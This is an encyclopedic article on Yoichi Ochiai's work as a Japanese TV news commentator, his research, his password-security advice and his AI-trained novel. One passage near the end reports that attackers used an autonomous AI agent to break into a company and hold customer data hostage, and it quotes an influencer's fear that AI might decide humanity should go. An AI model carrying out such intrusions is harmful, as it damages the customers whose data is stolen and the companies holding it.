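# Yoichi Ochiai as a news commentator on Japanese television

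## Who Ochiai is and what a commentator does on Japanese news

Yoichi Ochiai (born 1987) is a Japanese media artist, computer scientist and entrepreneur. From 2018 until March 2024 he was also a regular commentator on "news zero", the late-evening news programme of the commercial broadcaster Nippon TV. On Japanese television a commentator is a studio guest, usually not a journalist, whom the anchor asks for short reactions to news items. Ochiai did this alongside his main work at a university, in a company and in galleries, and most of what he could offer a news programme came from that work.

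### Research, business and government

Ochiai took his first degree at the University of Tsukuba and his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2015, where he was the first student in his graduate school to finish ahead of schedule. In a profile from when he was 31, he also mentions a research internship at Microsoft in the United States. He joined Tsukuba as an assistant professor in 2015, opened the Digital Nature laboratory there the same year, and became an associate professor in 2017. Also in 2015, he founded Pixie Dust Technologies, a company that makes products based on controlling waves such as sound. It listed on Nasdaq in 2023 and went private again a year later. Some of the laboratory's research is practical. In 2022, he and his colleagues published a study of live captions on a transparent display for deaf and hard-of-hearing visitors on a museum tour.

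Ochiai has also advised the government. His website dates his first appointment, as an expert on a Cabinet Office panel about intellectual property, to 2017. More followed from 2019, starting with the council that set the vision for the state's "Moonshot" research programme and a working group on future innovation under the health and economy ministries. In 2020 he joined a working group on the bills for digital reform, and in 2021 panels on social security and industrial policy. These years overlap with his time on "news zero". Like other commentators, he came from outside the television station, but if he discussed the government's digital plans on air after 2020, he was discussing plans he had advised on.

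Also in 2020, he became one of the producers of Expo 2025, the world's fair in Osaka. His pavilion there, null², was covered in a mirrored membrane that moved and distorted the reflection of its surroundings. Inside, visitors met digital doubles of themselves, generated on the spot. Casa BRUTUS's *落合陽一〈null²〉が横浜に転生* (2026) reports that the crowd around the pavilion on the Expo's last night was so dense that people could not move, and that null² will return in Yokohama as a permanent museum theatre. His latest project is a first novel. According to Real Sound's *1文字も書いていない？* (2026), an AI system trained on 350 million characters of Ochiai's personal data wrote it.

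### Digital nature

The laboratory is named after "digital nature", Ochiai's central idea that computing will become so pervasive that nobody can tell it apart from nature. In *Artist Statement*, he describes a material world that has mass and a world of data that has none, and says the two are merging. An ordinary screen is a fixed object that shows changing pictures, but one kind of display he builds uses ultrasound to control how a surface reflects light. The picture comes from a change in how the material itself behaves, so it is hard to say where the object stops and the data begins. He ties the idea to the Daoist thinkers Laozi and Zhuangzi, for whom all things keep changing and nothing has a settled form, and he calls media art the folk craft of digital nature. It is not always clear whether this is a forecast about technology or a way of looking at it, though the statement reads more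 like the latter.

Journalists noticed before he joined "news zero" that ideas like this are hard to fit into a television slot. The introduction to *落合陽一はいかにして“魔法使い”になったのか？* (2017), published on Weekly Playboy's news site, Shūpure News, says he had gained a following from variety shows, where his extreme fondness for gummy sweets attracted notice. It adds that his research, art and vision of the future were difficult to cover in a programme's running time, and that the general public knew little about them.

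### How a commentator gets a turn to speak

Producers choose the commentators. According to FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Top 30 Commentators Revealed for Potential Viewership Rankings*, a 2024 article from a weekly tabloid that relies on unnamed insiders, stations use past ratings and viewer surveys to calculate a "potential viewership" figure for individual performers, and one producer said it serves as a reference in casting. Producers also seem to want a mix. The television critic Takashi Kimura argued in the article that a panel made up entirely of sharp-tongued commentators could not last, so a programme also needs some people whom nobody expects to comment well. Ochiai was roughly the opposite kind of commentator. A Nippon TV insider thought that nobody surpassed him on digital topics, but said that viewers complained about his sloppy T-shirts, and the magazine ranked him 22nd out of 30. If the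 figures are genuine, his expertise was a reason to book him but did little to raise his score.

The most detailed evidence on what happens in the studio comes from *ニュース番組における解説機能の役割* ("The role of the explanatory function in news programmes"), by Chung, Toda and Kunieda, three doctoral students at Sophia University in Tokyo. They recorded five weekdays of television in November 2008, studied 23 programmes on the commercial channels and counted 212 commentators. About 45% were entertainers, athletes, writers and the like, 30% were outside experts such as scholars, lawyers and business people, and 24% were journalists. The recordings were made ten years before Ochiai's first season, so the proportions may well have shifted.

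An anchor introduces the item, and a filmed report gives the facts. While the film runs, the commentator's face may stay on screen in a small corner window, which Japanese broadcasters call a "wipe". Back in the studio, the anchor asks for the commentator's view, then either follows up on the answer or moves on to the next item.

Commentators usually speak briefly. Chung and colleagues measured turns and characters rather than seconds. On the day of an explosion in the Shibuya district of Tokyo, three commentators spoke, and each made a single remark. On politics, journalists talked the most, with 44.7% of the turns and 59.9% of the characters. When programmes covered the G20 financial summit, 31 commentators sat in the studios over two days, but only nine spoke, while the others smiled and nodded.

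A programme chooses an expert to interview because of the story, whereas a regular commentator discusses whatever stories come up. The 2008 recordings contain both arrangements. One programme brought in the former sumo grand champion Akebono to talk about a sumo controversy, while elsewhere a former volleyball player and a former skier gave their thoughts on a gymnast's retirement. Commentary also differs from a reporter's analysis, because a reporter has investigated the story. NHK, the public broadcaster, has an office of staff commentators for analysis, which is partly why the researchers left NHK out of their sample. An outside commentator may know little more about the event than viewers who have just watched the same film. After the Shibuya explosion, several commentators guessed at what the people responsible had known about the law on storing gunpowder, and called for tighter rules.

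Chung and colleagues concluded that commentators no longer served to explain the news. They had expected a variety of guests to bring a variety of views, but mostly found agreement. On sport, 76.2% of remarks agreed with an earlier remark and 1.3% disagreed. They overstate this a little when they write that agreement passed one half in every field, since their own figure for politics is 37%. The science result bears most on Ochiai. Only one of the 43 news topics was classified as science, a story about a mother who was an astronaut. About 90% of the comments on it were personal impressions, many of them about husbands and childcare, and entertainers made nearly two thirds of them. Having a computer scientist as a commentator is at least a plausible remedy.

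The same recordings provide some support for the remedy. When the newscaster Tetsuya Chikushi died, programmes invited people who had worked with him, and viewers got far more background than on any other topic. So a short comment can be informative if the producers choose someone who knows the subject.

### Todoroki's case against conversation in the news

A more basic complaint is that news should not be a conversation at all. Rika Todoroki, a linguist at Kansai Gaidai University, argues in *メディアで使用される言語の特徴* ("Features of the language used in the media", 2024) that Japanese news has adopted its manner of speaking from entertainment. She draws on examples from broadcasts between 1974 and 2023, mostly from NHK.

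Todoroki describes two habits, and the first is holding back the main point. In a 1974 bulletin, the presenter opened with savings accounts that came with a lottery ticket and joked about the odds of winning before getting to the subject, inflation. Presenters can also do this within a single sentence. In 2022 an NHK presenter began with "what Xi Jinping stressed again was", and the programme played a clip before giving the answer, unification with Taiwan. Her best example is a 2023 on-screen headline about a loss-making railway that would stay open because of a shortage of drivers. The headline is confusing because it leaves out that the shortage is of bus drivers, and there aren't enough of them to run the buses meant to replace the railway. Todoroki thinks the puzzle is deliberate, a device also used on quiz shows, since the screen had room for the word "bus".

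The other habit is to divide the talking among several people. Newsreaders used to speak alone to the camera. Now they introduce items in pairs and chat when the film ends. One NHK announcer, for example, addressed a colleague by name and said he would love to see her try the midwinter cold-water ritual in the report. In 2019 two announcers acted out a ticket scam in a short skit. Todoroki includes the "wipe" window here too, because the people shown in it often react and murmur during reports that once had only the reporter's voice.

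She objects because people need correct information quickly, and sometimes urgently, and a presenter who saves the main point for last delays it. She argues that having several speakers distracts the viewer, and that facial expressions are a problem because they can't be retracted. If an announcer looks happy while reporting a discovery that later proves to be a fabrication, the station can retract the false sentence but not the expression. She also cites the news standards of the American network CBS, which require the sharpest possible line between news and entertainment.

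Todoroki writes about newsreaders and entertainers who present the news, not outside experts, so it is debatable how much of this applies to someone like Ochiai. Her complaint about delay mostly does not apply to him, because the report has normally given the facts before the anchor asks for a comment. Her complaint about attention fits better, because a commentator adds another voice to a short item. But she supports it only by reasoning, without testing viewers, and it seems just as possible that a question and a plain answer help people follow a technical story.

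The defence she quotes comes from an interested party. Noriyuki Higashiyama, an entertainer who had presented a Sunday news programme, had just taken over the talent agency Johnny & Associates when a reporter asked him in September 2023 why its stars should present the news at all. He replied that about 80% of young people do not watch the news, and that a familiar face might help them understand a little more of politics and the world. He gave no source for the number, and his agency had performers on several news programmes. His argument still has some force, because even a perfectly delivered bulletin doesn't inform people who aren't watching. Todoroki accepts the aim but doubts that it justifies any loss of speed or accuracy. A producer could have defended using Ochiai on the same grounds, since he was already familiar from television, and on the better grounds that he knew the subject.

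### The programme

"news zero" has aired live on Nippon TV and its affiliated stations late in the evening from Monday to Friday since 2 October 2006, according to Plex's *news zero*. The exact slot has varied. Fujitsu's *森岡紘一朗、 髙橋英輝が日本テレビ 「NEWS ZERO」に出演* (2016), a notice about two of the company's race walkers, lists a Monday edition from 23:00 to 23:59. At that hour most viewers who care about the day's events already know about them, so there is more reason for a programme to offer reactions.

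The programme's title was in capitals until the end of September 2018. The change to lower case coincided with the arrival of a new main anchor, Yumiko Udo, who had spent her career as an announcer at NHK. According to the programme description in TheTVDB's *news zero* (2021), the show aims to turn the day's important news into the viewer's own concern (*jibungoto*), which is close to a commentator's job. It also covers sport and culture. Sho Sakurai, a member of the pop group Arashi, was among the presenters, so the programme also had the mixture of news and show business that worries Todoroki. Ochiai joined in the same year as Udo, and both left in spring 2024.

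Takahiko Fujii, a long-standing Nippon TV announcer, took over that April and was still the main anchor in June 2026, when Excite News's *『小5クイズ』賞金1000万円獲得者誕生へ* mentioned him in a report on a quiz show. In October 2024 the programme added rotating "partners" from Tuesday to Thursday, among them a former idol singer, an artist and a professional climber. According to insiders in FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Declining Viewership of News Zero Despite Major Revamp*, household ratings fell from 5–7% under Udo to 4–5%, although a general election special reached 8.7%. One of them concluded that viewers wanted straightforward news from "news zero". This is only weak evidence against Higashiyama's reasoning, because the programme had also lost a popular anchor in the same year and election nights draw their own audience.

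## What Ochiai said on news zero

Ochiai's dates on "news zero" are easier to establish than what he said there. His website lists the programme from 2018 with no end date. He probably did not update the list after he left, since its newest programme began in 2020 and the career entries stop in 2022. The list also gives no weekday or job title, so "commentator" here describes what he did and may not be what the programme called him.

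Ochiai may have started when Udo took over in October 2018, the date given in the online biography *Yumiko Udo*, since a change of anchor is a natural time to bring in new guests. The programme's name also appears on the website in the newer lower-case style, which fits that date, though he could have typed it that way later. He had appeared on another Nippon TV programme, "SENSORS", since 2014, and it ended in 2018.

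None of this gives the wording of anything he said on "news zero". A commentator's short, live remarks can disappear from public view unless a journalist reports them. To study what commentators say, Chung and colleagues had to record 42 hours and 17 minutes of television and transcribe the relevant parts themselves. The University of Tsukuba's *MEDIA PRESENTATION*, the 2019 list of media coverage for Ochiai's laboratory, lists none of his broadcasts. Its six items are all from print or the web, including two newspaper articles about technology for Japan's ageing population, in The Straits Times and The Japan Times.

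His research and appointments at least show that he would have had first-hand knowledge of building AI tools and technology for disabled and older people. The University of Tsukuba's researcher directory lists a grant from 2018 to 2021 for work on creative cooperation between human and machine intelligence. In 2022 he and his colleagues published papers on a navigation system for electric wheelchairs in a nursing home and on software that describes colours in words for visually impaired people.

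On other subjects he would have been closer to an interested party. In 2020 he joined an Environment Ministry group on Japan's future after the pandemic, and in 2021 he joined a committee planning the government's "Digital Day". He was also working on his Expo 2025 pavilion for most of his time on the programme.

### A comment on leaked data

On 11 October 2026, after leaving "news zero", Ochiai spoke on "Sunday Japon", a programme on a different network, TBS, that mixes news with celebrity talk. His website lists him as appearing on it since 2015, three years before "news zero". J-CAST News's *サイバー界の天才・落合陽一さんの警告* (2026) reports both the question he was asked and his answer.

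The news item covered a series of data leaks from Japanese companies, involving up to 73.41 million records in two weeks. The programme asked Ochiai what viewers should do, given that their details had probably already leaked.

He began by warning that most notices telling people their data has reached the dark web, the part of the internet where stolen data is traded, are phishing, or attempts to trick people into handing over their details. He said the same of most websites that offer to check whether someone's data has leaked. When a worried person types in an email address and then a password, the password leaks too. He asked viewers to stop using such sites.

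Another guest, Aruno Nakanishi of the pop group Nogizaka46, complained that she forgets complicated passwords and always ends up on the "forgot your password" page. Ochiai recommended first using passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or their face. For the remaining passwords, he recommended the password manager that Microsoft, Google or Apple provides for the person's device. He said that passwords people rarely use and tell nobody, such as those for cryptocurrency, should be written on paper and never put into a computer.

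### How well the advice holds up

Ochiai put passkeys first because, he said, only a public key leaves the device. The article does not quote him explaining this. When someone sets up a passkey, their phone creates two linked cryptographic keys. The website receives the public key, and the private key stays with the user. At each login, the website sends a new random message, and the phone checks the user's fingerprint or face before signing the message with the private key. The website then uses the public key to check the signature.

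Ochiai's recommendation of passkeys is relevant to the news item because thieves can't log in with a stolen database of public keys. If they steal a company's password database, they may be able to use the passwords on its site or on others where people chose the same ones. A passkey also works only on the website it was made for, so a fake site cannot collect it. This connects his recommendation to his warning about phishing, though he is not quoted as making the connection.

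His wording was slightly too simple, though not in a way that changes what a viewer should do. The phone sends the public key once, at the start, and signatures after that. Apple and Google can also copy private keys between a user's devices in encrypted form, so the public key and signatures are not quite all that leaves the phone.

The warning about leak-checking sites is more debatable. Ochiai gave no figure for "mostly", and some of these services are genuine. The well-known free service Have I Been Pwned needs only an email address to search for leaks. The password managers he recommended can also alert users when a saved password appears in a known leak. A viewer who took him literally might ignore a real alert and keep using a stolen password. Still, most viewers cannot easily tell a genuine notice from a fake one, so a blunt rule is probably safer for them than a subtle one. A better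 short rule would have been to ignore the link in any such notice, open the affected service directly, and change the password there.

Ochiai's answer mostly left out the rest of the leaked data. Passkeys protect accounts, but not the names, addresses and telephone numbers that companies have already leaked, which criminals can use to make later phishing messages more convincing. The reported answer also doesn't cover what the companies should have done differently. This is partly because the programme had asked about viewers' own precautions, but the answer shifted the focus from corporate security to personal habits.

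J-CAST's retelling lost more of the advice's detail. A subheading called paper the safe choice, and the writer concluded that handwriting was safest after all, then joked that he would probably forget where he had put the note. In the answer as quoted, Ochiai put paper third and meant it for a few rarely used secrets. Someone who read only the subheading could get nearly the reverse of Ochiai's order.

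J-CAST called Ochiai a genius of the cyber world in a headline. His university entry lists human interfaces and the study of how computers handle human perception and feeling among his specialities, but not security. His expertise was still relevant to Nakanishi's problem, which was that people cannot remember what security systems require them to remember, because that is a problem of interface design. A security researcher would have been a better guest to explain how the attackers had broken into the companies.

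### AI and the same story

Ochiai made no prediction in the reported exchange. The leaks continued afterwards. By 27 October, GMO Internet Group had announced that attackers were holding its customers' data hostage. According to J-CAST News's *岸谷蘭丸、AIに戦慄* (2026), they had used an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The article mainly covers the reaction of the influencer Ranmaru Kishitani, who wrote on X that he could think of no similar risk in human history. He feared AI would decide the Earth was better off without people.

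Ochiai's reported answer doesn't mention AI safety, losing control of AI or regulation. He had been asked about passwords, so the omission is poor evidence of his views on these subjects, and even poorer evidence of what he raised during his years on "news zero". He talks about AI at length elsewhere, for instance in his September 2026 interview with Real Sound about his AI-written novel. His password advice would be the same whether a person or an AI agent was trying to get into the account. But how companies protect the data they hold, which he left out, matters more when AI agents can break into companies.

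## Documentaries, discussion programmes and public standing

Longer programmes gave Ochiai more time to explain his ideas than a news comment did. They also gave him more say over the subject, because a documentary crew films his own work and a programme bearing his name can follow his interests.

### What the longer programmes added

The documentary series Jōnetsu Tairiku (roughly "continent of passion"), made by the Osaka broadcaster MBS, follows one person per episode. Kengo Kuma and Associates' *Media* (2024), an architecture firm's notice about an episode on its founder, gives the slot as Sunday night from 23:00 to 23:30. That episode was the 1,300th, and an extended version was free online for a week. The slot is short, especially after advertisements, but it gives the subject far more time than a commentator gets for a news item.

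A television series about passion has also profiled Ochiai. The episode's date and contents are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether it helped him join "news zero" or resulted from his work there. The format suits his displays, which are hard to describe but easy to film. However, a profile has no second guest who might disagree, and the series' producers have little reason to choose people they don't admire. A feature-length documentary, *Farewell, Homosapiens*, directed by Kosuke Mori, later covered null², his pavilion at Expo 2025. Museums in Osaka and Tokyo screened it, so much of its audience had probably heard of him already.

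Ochiai was the guide on NHK's "Zoom Back x Ochiai" rather than its subject. The series looked at the past to think about the future, whereas news commentary usually stays with the day's events. NHK's publishing company released a book of the series in 2022. The difficulty with this method is deciding which part of the past resembles the present, because history alone doesn't settle that. Someone who compares AI with the printing press, for example, will expect a different future from someone who compares it with nuclear weapons.

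Ochiai has hosted the discussion programme Weekly Ochiai for the business news service NewsPicks since 2017, and it has run for more than 300 episodes. He talks with guests about their fields, so he asks many of the questions. In March 2026 Sony CSL, Sony's computer science research company, announced that its president, Hiroaki Kitano, had appeared on the programme to discuss his research and the relationship between AI and society.

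Kitano is a good example of a guest who needs time to explain his ideas. He helped found RoboCup, the robot football competition, and has proposed building an AI scientist that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. To judge that proposal, a viewer has to know how much the system would do alone and how anyone would check its results. A commentator who spoke only once could say little more than that the idea was exciting or alarming.

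One weakness of the programme is that host and guest were probably on familiar terms, since Jun Rekimoto, who supervised Ochiai's doctorate, has long worked at Sony CSL. Familiarity helps a technical conversation but makes awkward questions less likely. The audiences also differ, because people choose to watch Weekly Ochiai, while many viewers of "news zero" came across him by accident between the headlines and the sport. If television made him a public voice on AI, those viewers matter most, because they would not have looked for him.

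### The buzzword award

The most direct evidence that the public connects Ochiai with AI comes from December 2023, when the organisers of Japan's annual buzzword awards gave him the prize for "generative AI". *That “Are” Thing Named Word of the Year in Japan for 2023* (2023) lists the term among the ten finalists that the publisher Jiyū Kokumin Sha announced on 1 December. The top prize went to *are* ("that thing"), which the manager of the Hanshin Tigers baseball team used to avoid naming the championship his team was chasing.

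Unseen Japan's *Japan’s Hot New Buzzwords of 2023* (2023) explains that the awards go to people and groups who were involved in starting each trend. The connection is obvious for *are* but looser for Ochiai, who did not invent generative AI or coin the term. The boom began with products from American companies, above all OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The organisers' reasons for choosing him are unconfirmed. They may have wanted someone who could explain a technical term to an audience, and a computer scientist with a familiar face was a convenient choice. If so, the award is stronger evidence that he was already well known and good at explaining than that he helped start the trend.

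When Ochiai received the award in December 2023, he had been on "news zero" for about five years and had a few months left. His books with generative AI in the title came later, so they cannot have earned him the award. He edited *Generative AI ga Kaeru Mirai* ("The Future Changed by Generative AI"), published in 2024, and *Neko demo Wakaru Seiseikai*, a guide meant to be simple enough for a cat to understand, followed in 2025. In 2023, when most Japanese people first heard of ChatGPT, the late-evening news programme was one of the places where they could have heard him discuss it.

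This is about the best argument for television's influence, but it has a large gap because no confirmed remark that Ochiai made on "news zero" about generative AI survives. He was also hosting Weekly Ochiai throughout the year and writing constantly online, and the timing fits the influence of all three equally well.

### The education ministry's prize

In April 2025 Ochiai and three colleagues received a prize from the education ministry in its category for public understanding of science. The citation in the ministry's winners' list, *令和7年度 科学技術分野の文部科学大臣表彰 科学技術賞* (2025), is for promoting understanding of physical and cognitive diversity by putting AI to use in society, and it does not mention television.

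Ochiai, Ken Endo, Yusuke Sugano and Tatsuya Honda run xDiversity, an organisation that adapts machine learning to people with different bodies and abilities. Its projects have included self-driving wheelchairs, walking with prosthetic legs and concerts designed for deaf audiences. Endo is a senior researcher at Sony CSL, Kitano's company, and Sugano is an associate professor at the University of Tokyo. Honda leads Fujitsu's project on Ontenna, a small device that turns sound into vibration and light so that deaf people can sense it. The three shared the prize with Ochiai, though none of them is a television personality.

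The University of Tsukuba nominated the group. According to the ministry's nomination guidelines, the commendations are meant to encourage people who work in science and technology and so raise the country's scientific level. The group's project was one of nine winners in the category, which honoured 29 people in all. Most of the other projects were also practical outreach. One team made a periodic table for every household to put on the wall, another promoted a geopark, and a third organised particle physics projects for secondary school students.

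Television may have played a part, since a university choosing whom to nominate for a prize in public understanding might well prefer someone the public has heard of. But the work, xDiversity, began as a publicly funded research project in 2017, probably before Ochiai joined "news zero".

The ministry has also rewarded him for research. He won its young scientists' award in 2023, and in April 2026 his laboratory announced another ministry prize, in the development category. The announcement appears among the news items on the Digital Nature Group's *SUI 2025 Best Demo Award* (2025), a page about a prize for avatars that people can create instantly and use on the web, on a phone or in virtual reality. His public standing therefore probably rests on his research as well as his commentary on technology.

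### The novel he did not type

Ochiai's first novel, *Subete wa Keisan de Dekite Iru* ("Everything Is Made of Computation"), published on 18 September 2026, gives a better idea of what he knows about AI. In it, Shin'ichi Miwa, a 29-year-old systems engineer, talks with an AI, which goes by the title of a Shinto priest, about unfair treatment at work, jealousy, marriage and the death of someone close to him. The book treats a human being as a computing device with a brain and a body.

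In an interview with Real Sound, Ochiai said he had not written a single character of it. He began by building a harness (the tools and rules within which a language model works) and a loop (the sequence of steps it repeats). The first drafts were poor, with flat narration and little that he found new as literature. Most people who want better writing from a model only adjust the harness, because training a large model is expensive. Ochiai also trained the model, starting in February 2026, and said it suddenly improved around July.

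Ochiai compared the 350 million characters of training text, all his own words, to 4,000 paperbacks. The underlying model could already produce Japanese, and this additional training made it more likely to produce the words he would choose. Some 20 million characters came from his posts on X and 25 million from the blogging platform note, together only about 15% of the 300 million characters he had written himself. He also went through emails, chat logs, old diaries from the social network mixi and the contents of a computer he had used as a student.

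Ochiai said that training a model on a person's books alone produces something like a parody, and that adding his roughly 250 academic papers gave it no more personality, because papers follow a set form. He found that private writing and speech made the difference. About 30 million characters of the training text were transcripts of interviews and conversations, so his years of talking in public became part of the material for the book. He described no comparison of models trained with and without each kind of text, so this is an engineer's impression and not a controlled result. It is plausible, though, since people vary more in their messages than in their papers.

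The extent of Ochiai's authorship is debatable. He followed a rule against changing the text himself or telling the AI which passage to fix, because the book would then no longer be made entirely by computation. AI also produced the afterword and the cover. Yet he supplied the words that shaped the model, designed the process and judged when the results were good enough. The phrase "not one character" is accurate about the typing but does little to settle the question of authorship. Ochiai openly describes his part as almost entirely engineering and preparing data.

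The interview's long format also let Ochiai explain an idea that would have taken up a whole item on a news programme. When he said that a novel can move forward on "texture" alone, the interviewer asked what he meant. He said he meant words that feel good without needing to mean anything, as in music and, to a lesser degree, poetry. Real Sound also added notes for readers on terms such as "large language model" and "harness engineering".

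The novel is weak evidence about television. It appeared more than two years after he left "news zero", and an AI-written novel by a well-known artist would have attracted interviewers anyway.

### Other explanations for his standing

Ochiai had an international reputation before he became a regular on television news. The University of Tsukuba's lists of press coverage for his laboratory include a June 2015 article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, about his project "Fairy Lights in Femtoseconds", and a December 2015 article in Smithsonian magazine about touchable holograms. The project used a laser that fires extremely short pulses. At its focus, the beam knocks electrons off molecules in the air, creating a plasma that glows. The researchers moved the focus quickly to draw small three-dimensional pictures in mid-air. People could touch the pictures because each pulse was so brief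 that it delivered little energy.

The university's list for the same year includes a web page that already called him a modern-day wizard, a nickname magazines still used years later. By 2017 he had also won five awards at Laval Virtual, a French virtual reality festival, according to his website. But this research was about light and sound, so it explains why journalists knew of him better than it explains why they would ask him about AI.

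He had also become known through the television variety shows that Shūpure News mentioned in 2017. His father, Nobuhiko Ochiai, is a well-known writer on international affairs. The surname may have helped him get a first hearing, but it hardly explains 300 episodes of a discussion programme.

Books probably did more than variety shows to spread his ideas. *Nihon Saikō Senryaku* ("Japan Revitalisation Strategy") came out in January 2018 and became a bestseller, according to Shūpure News, which also described his lecture course at Tsukuba as extremely popular. The book appeared under the NewsPicks Books label, so the company behind his discussion programme also had a share in his success as an author. Its editor, Kosuke Minowa, told Ochiai's students that he had no special ability and turned his access to people like Ochiai into content. Though modest, the remark fairly describes how a book,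 a lecture and a programme can promote one another.

Ochiai probably joined "news zero" nine months after the bestseller came out. If so, many readers already knew him as a commentator on Japan's future when the producers hired him. Television then gave him a larger and less interested audience.

It is harder to tell how his government work and television work affected each other, because most of the government work overlapped with his time on the programme. Officials may have noticed him on television, or producers may have valued a guest with official positions. He also had an older connection to government, because in 2010 the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, had named him a "super creator" under its Mitō programme for promising programmers. The career summary attached to Ochiai's *2023年度PMからのメッセージ*, a message to new applicants from his time as a project manager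 there, lists his research posts, councils and Expo role but no television. The omission shows that he could present himself as an authority without his broadcasting credits, but not how important they were, since young programmers had little use for them.

Ochiai's Expo 2025 pavilion, null², opened in April 2025, too late to explain either award. The buzzword award had already been given, and the deadline for nominations to the education ministry had passed in July 2024. The pavilion does help explain his fame since then. About 30 people applied for each available place, and a Casa BRUTUS headline introduced it as the pavilion that people hadn't been able to book. Visitors who met a digital double there had a more memorable encounter with his ideas than any news comment could provide.

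To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask people before and after 2018 whether they had heard of Ochiai and what they thought he was an expert in. Without such a survey, the dates support only the limited claim that television made him familiar to people who don't read about technology, while his reputation for having something to say about it came largely from elsewhere. He probably became a commentator on AI mainly because the arrival of ChatGPT created a sudden demand for people who could explain it.

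### Criticism

Ochiai's vocabulary offers more material for criticism than his T-shirts do. His 2017 column *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ*, written for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, contrasts the 20th century, a "century of images" dominated by mass media, with a "century of magic" in which computers are everywhere and nobody can see how they work. Digital nature would come next, and in his account it also erases the difference between humans and machines.

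Almost six years before ChatGPT, Ochiai wrote that people were becoming unable to tell whether they were talking to a program or a person, and that part has held up very well. His idea that matter and data will merge has held up much less well, since people can still easily tell a chair from a picture of one. He puts both under the same name, which makes the idea difficult to check, because a success in one area can seem to confirm the whole. In his defence, he was setting out a vision for fellow specialists, and he named the technologies he expected to lead there, including AI, so readers could at least follow each one separately.

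His optimism is open to a similar objection. In the afterword to his 2018 book *Digital Nature*, he wrote that technology could replace standardisation with diversity and free people from their obsession with individual happiness, and that this required only a vision and a passion for the future. His own projects suggest that it requires much more. xDiversity has depended on public research money, two universities and the laboratories of Sony and Fujitsu, and a self-driving wheelchair can't help someone whose nursing home can't pay for it. Ochiai's practice is more careful than his slogans, because he has spent years on particular devices for particular people, an approach that brings change slowly.

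He has also drawn criticism on social policy. Around the turn of 2019, the literary magazine *Bungakukai* published a conversation between him and the sociologist Noritoshi Furuichi that touched on the cost of end-of-life care. It is unconfirmed exactly what each man proposed or how Ochiai answered his critics, so the episode is a poor basis for judging his views. He still joined the government's social security panel in 2021.
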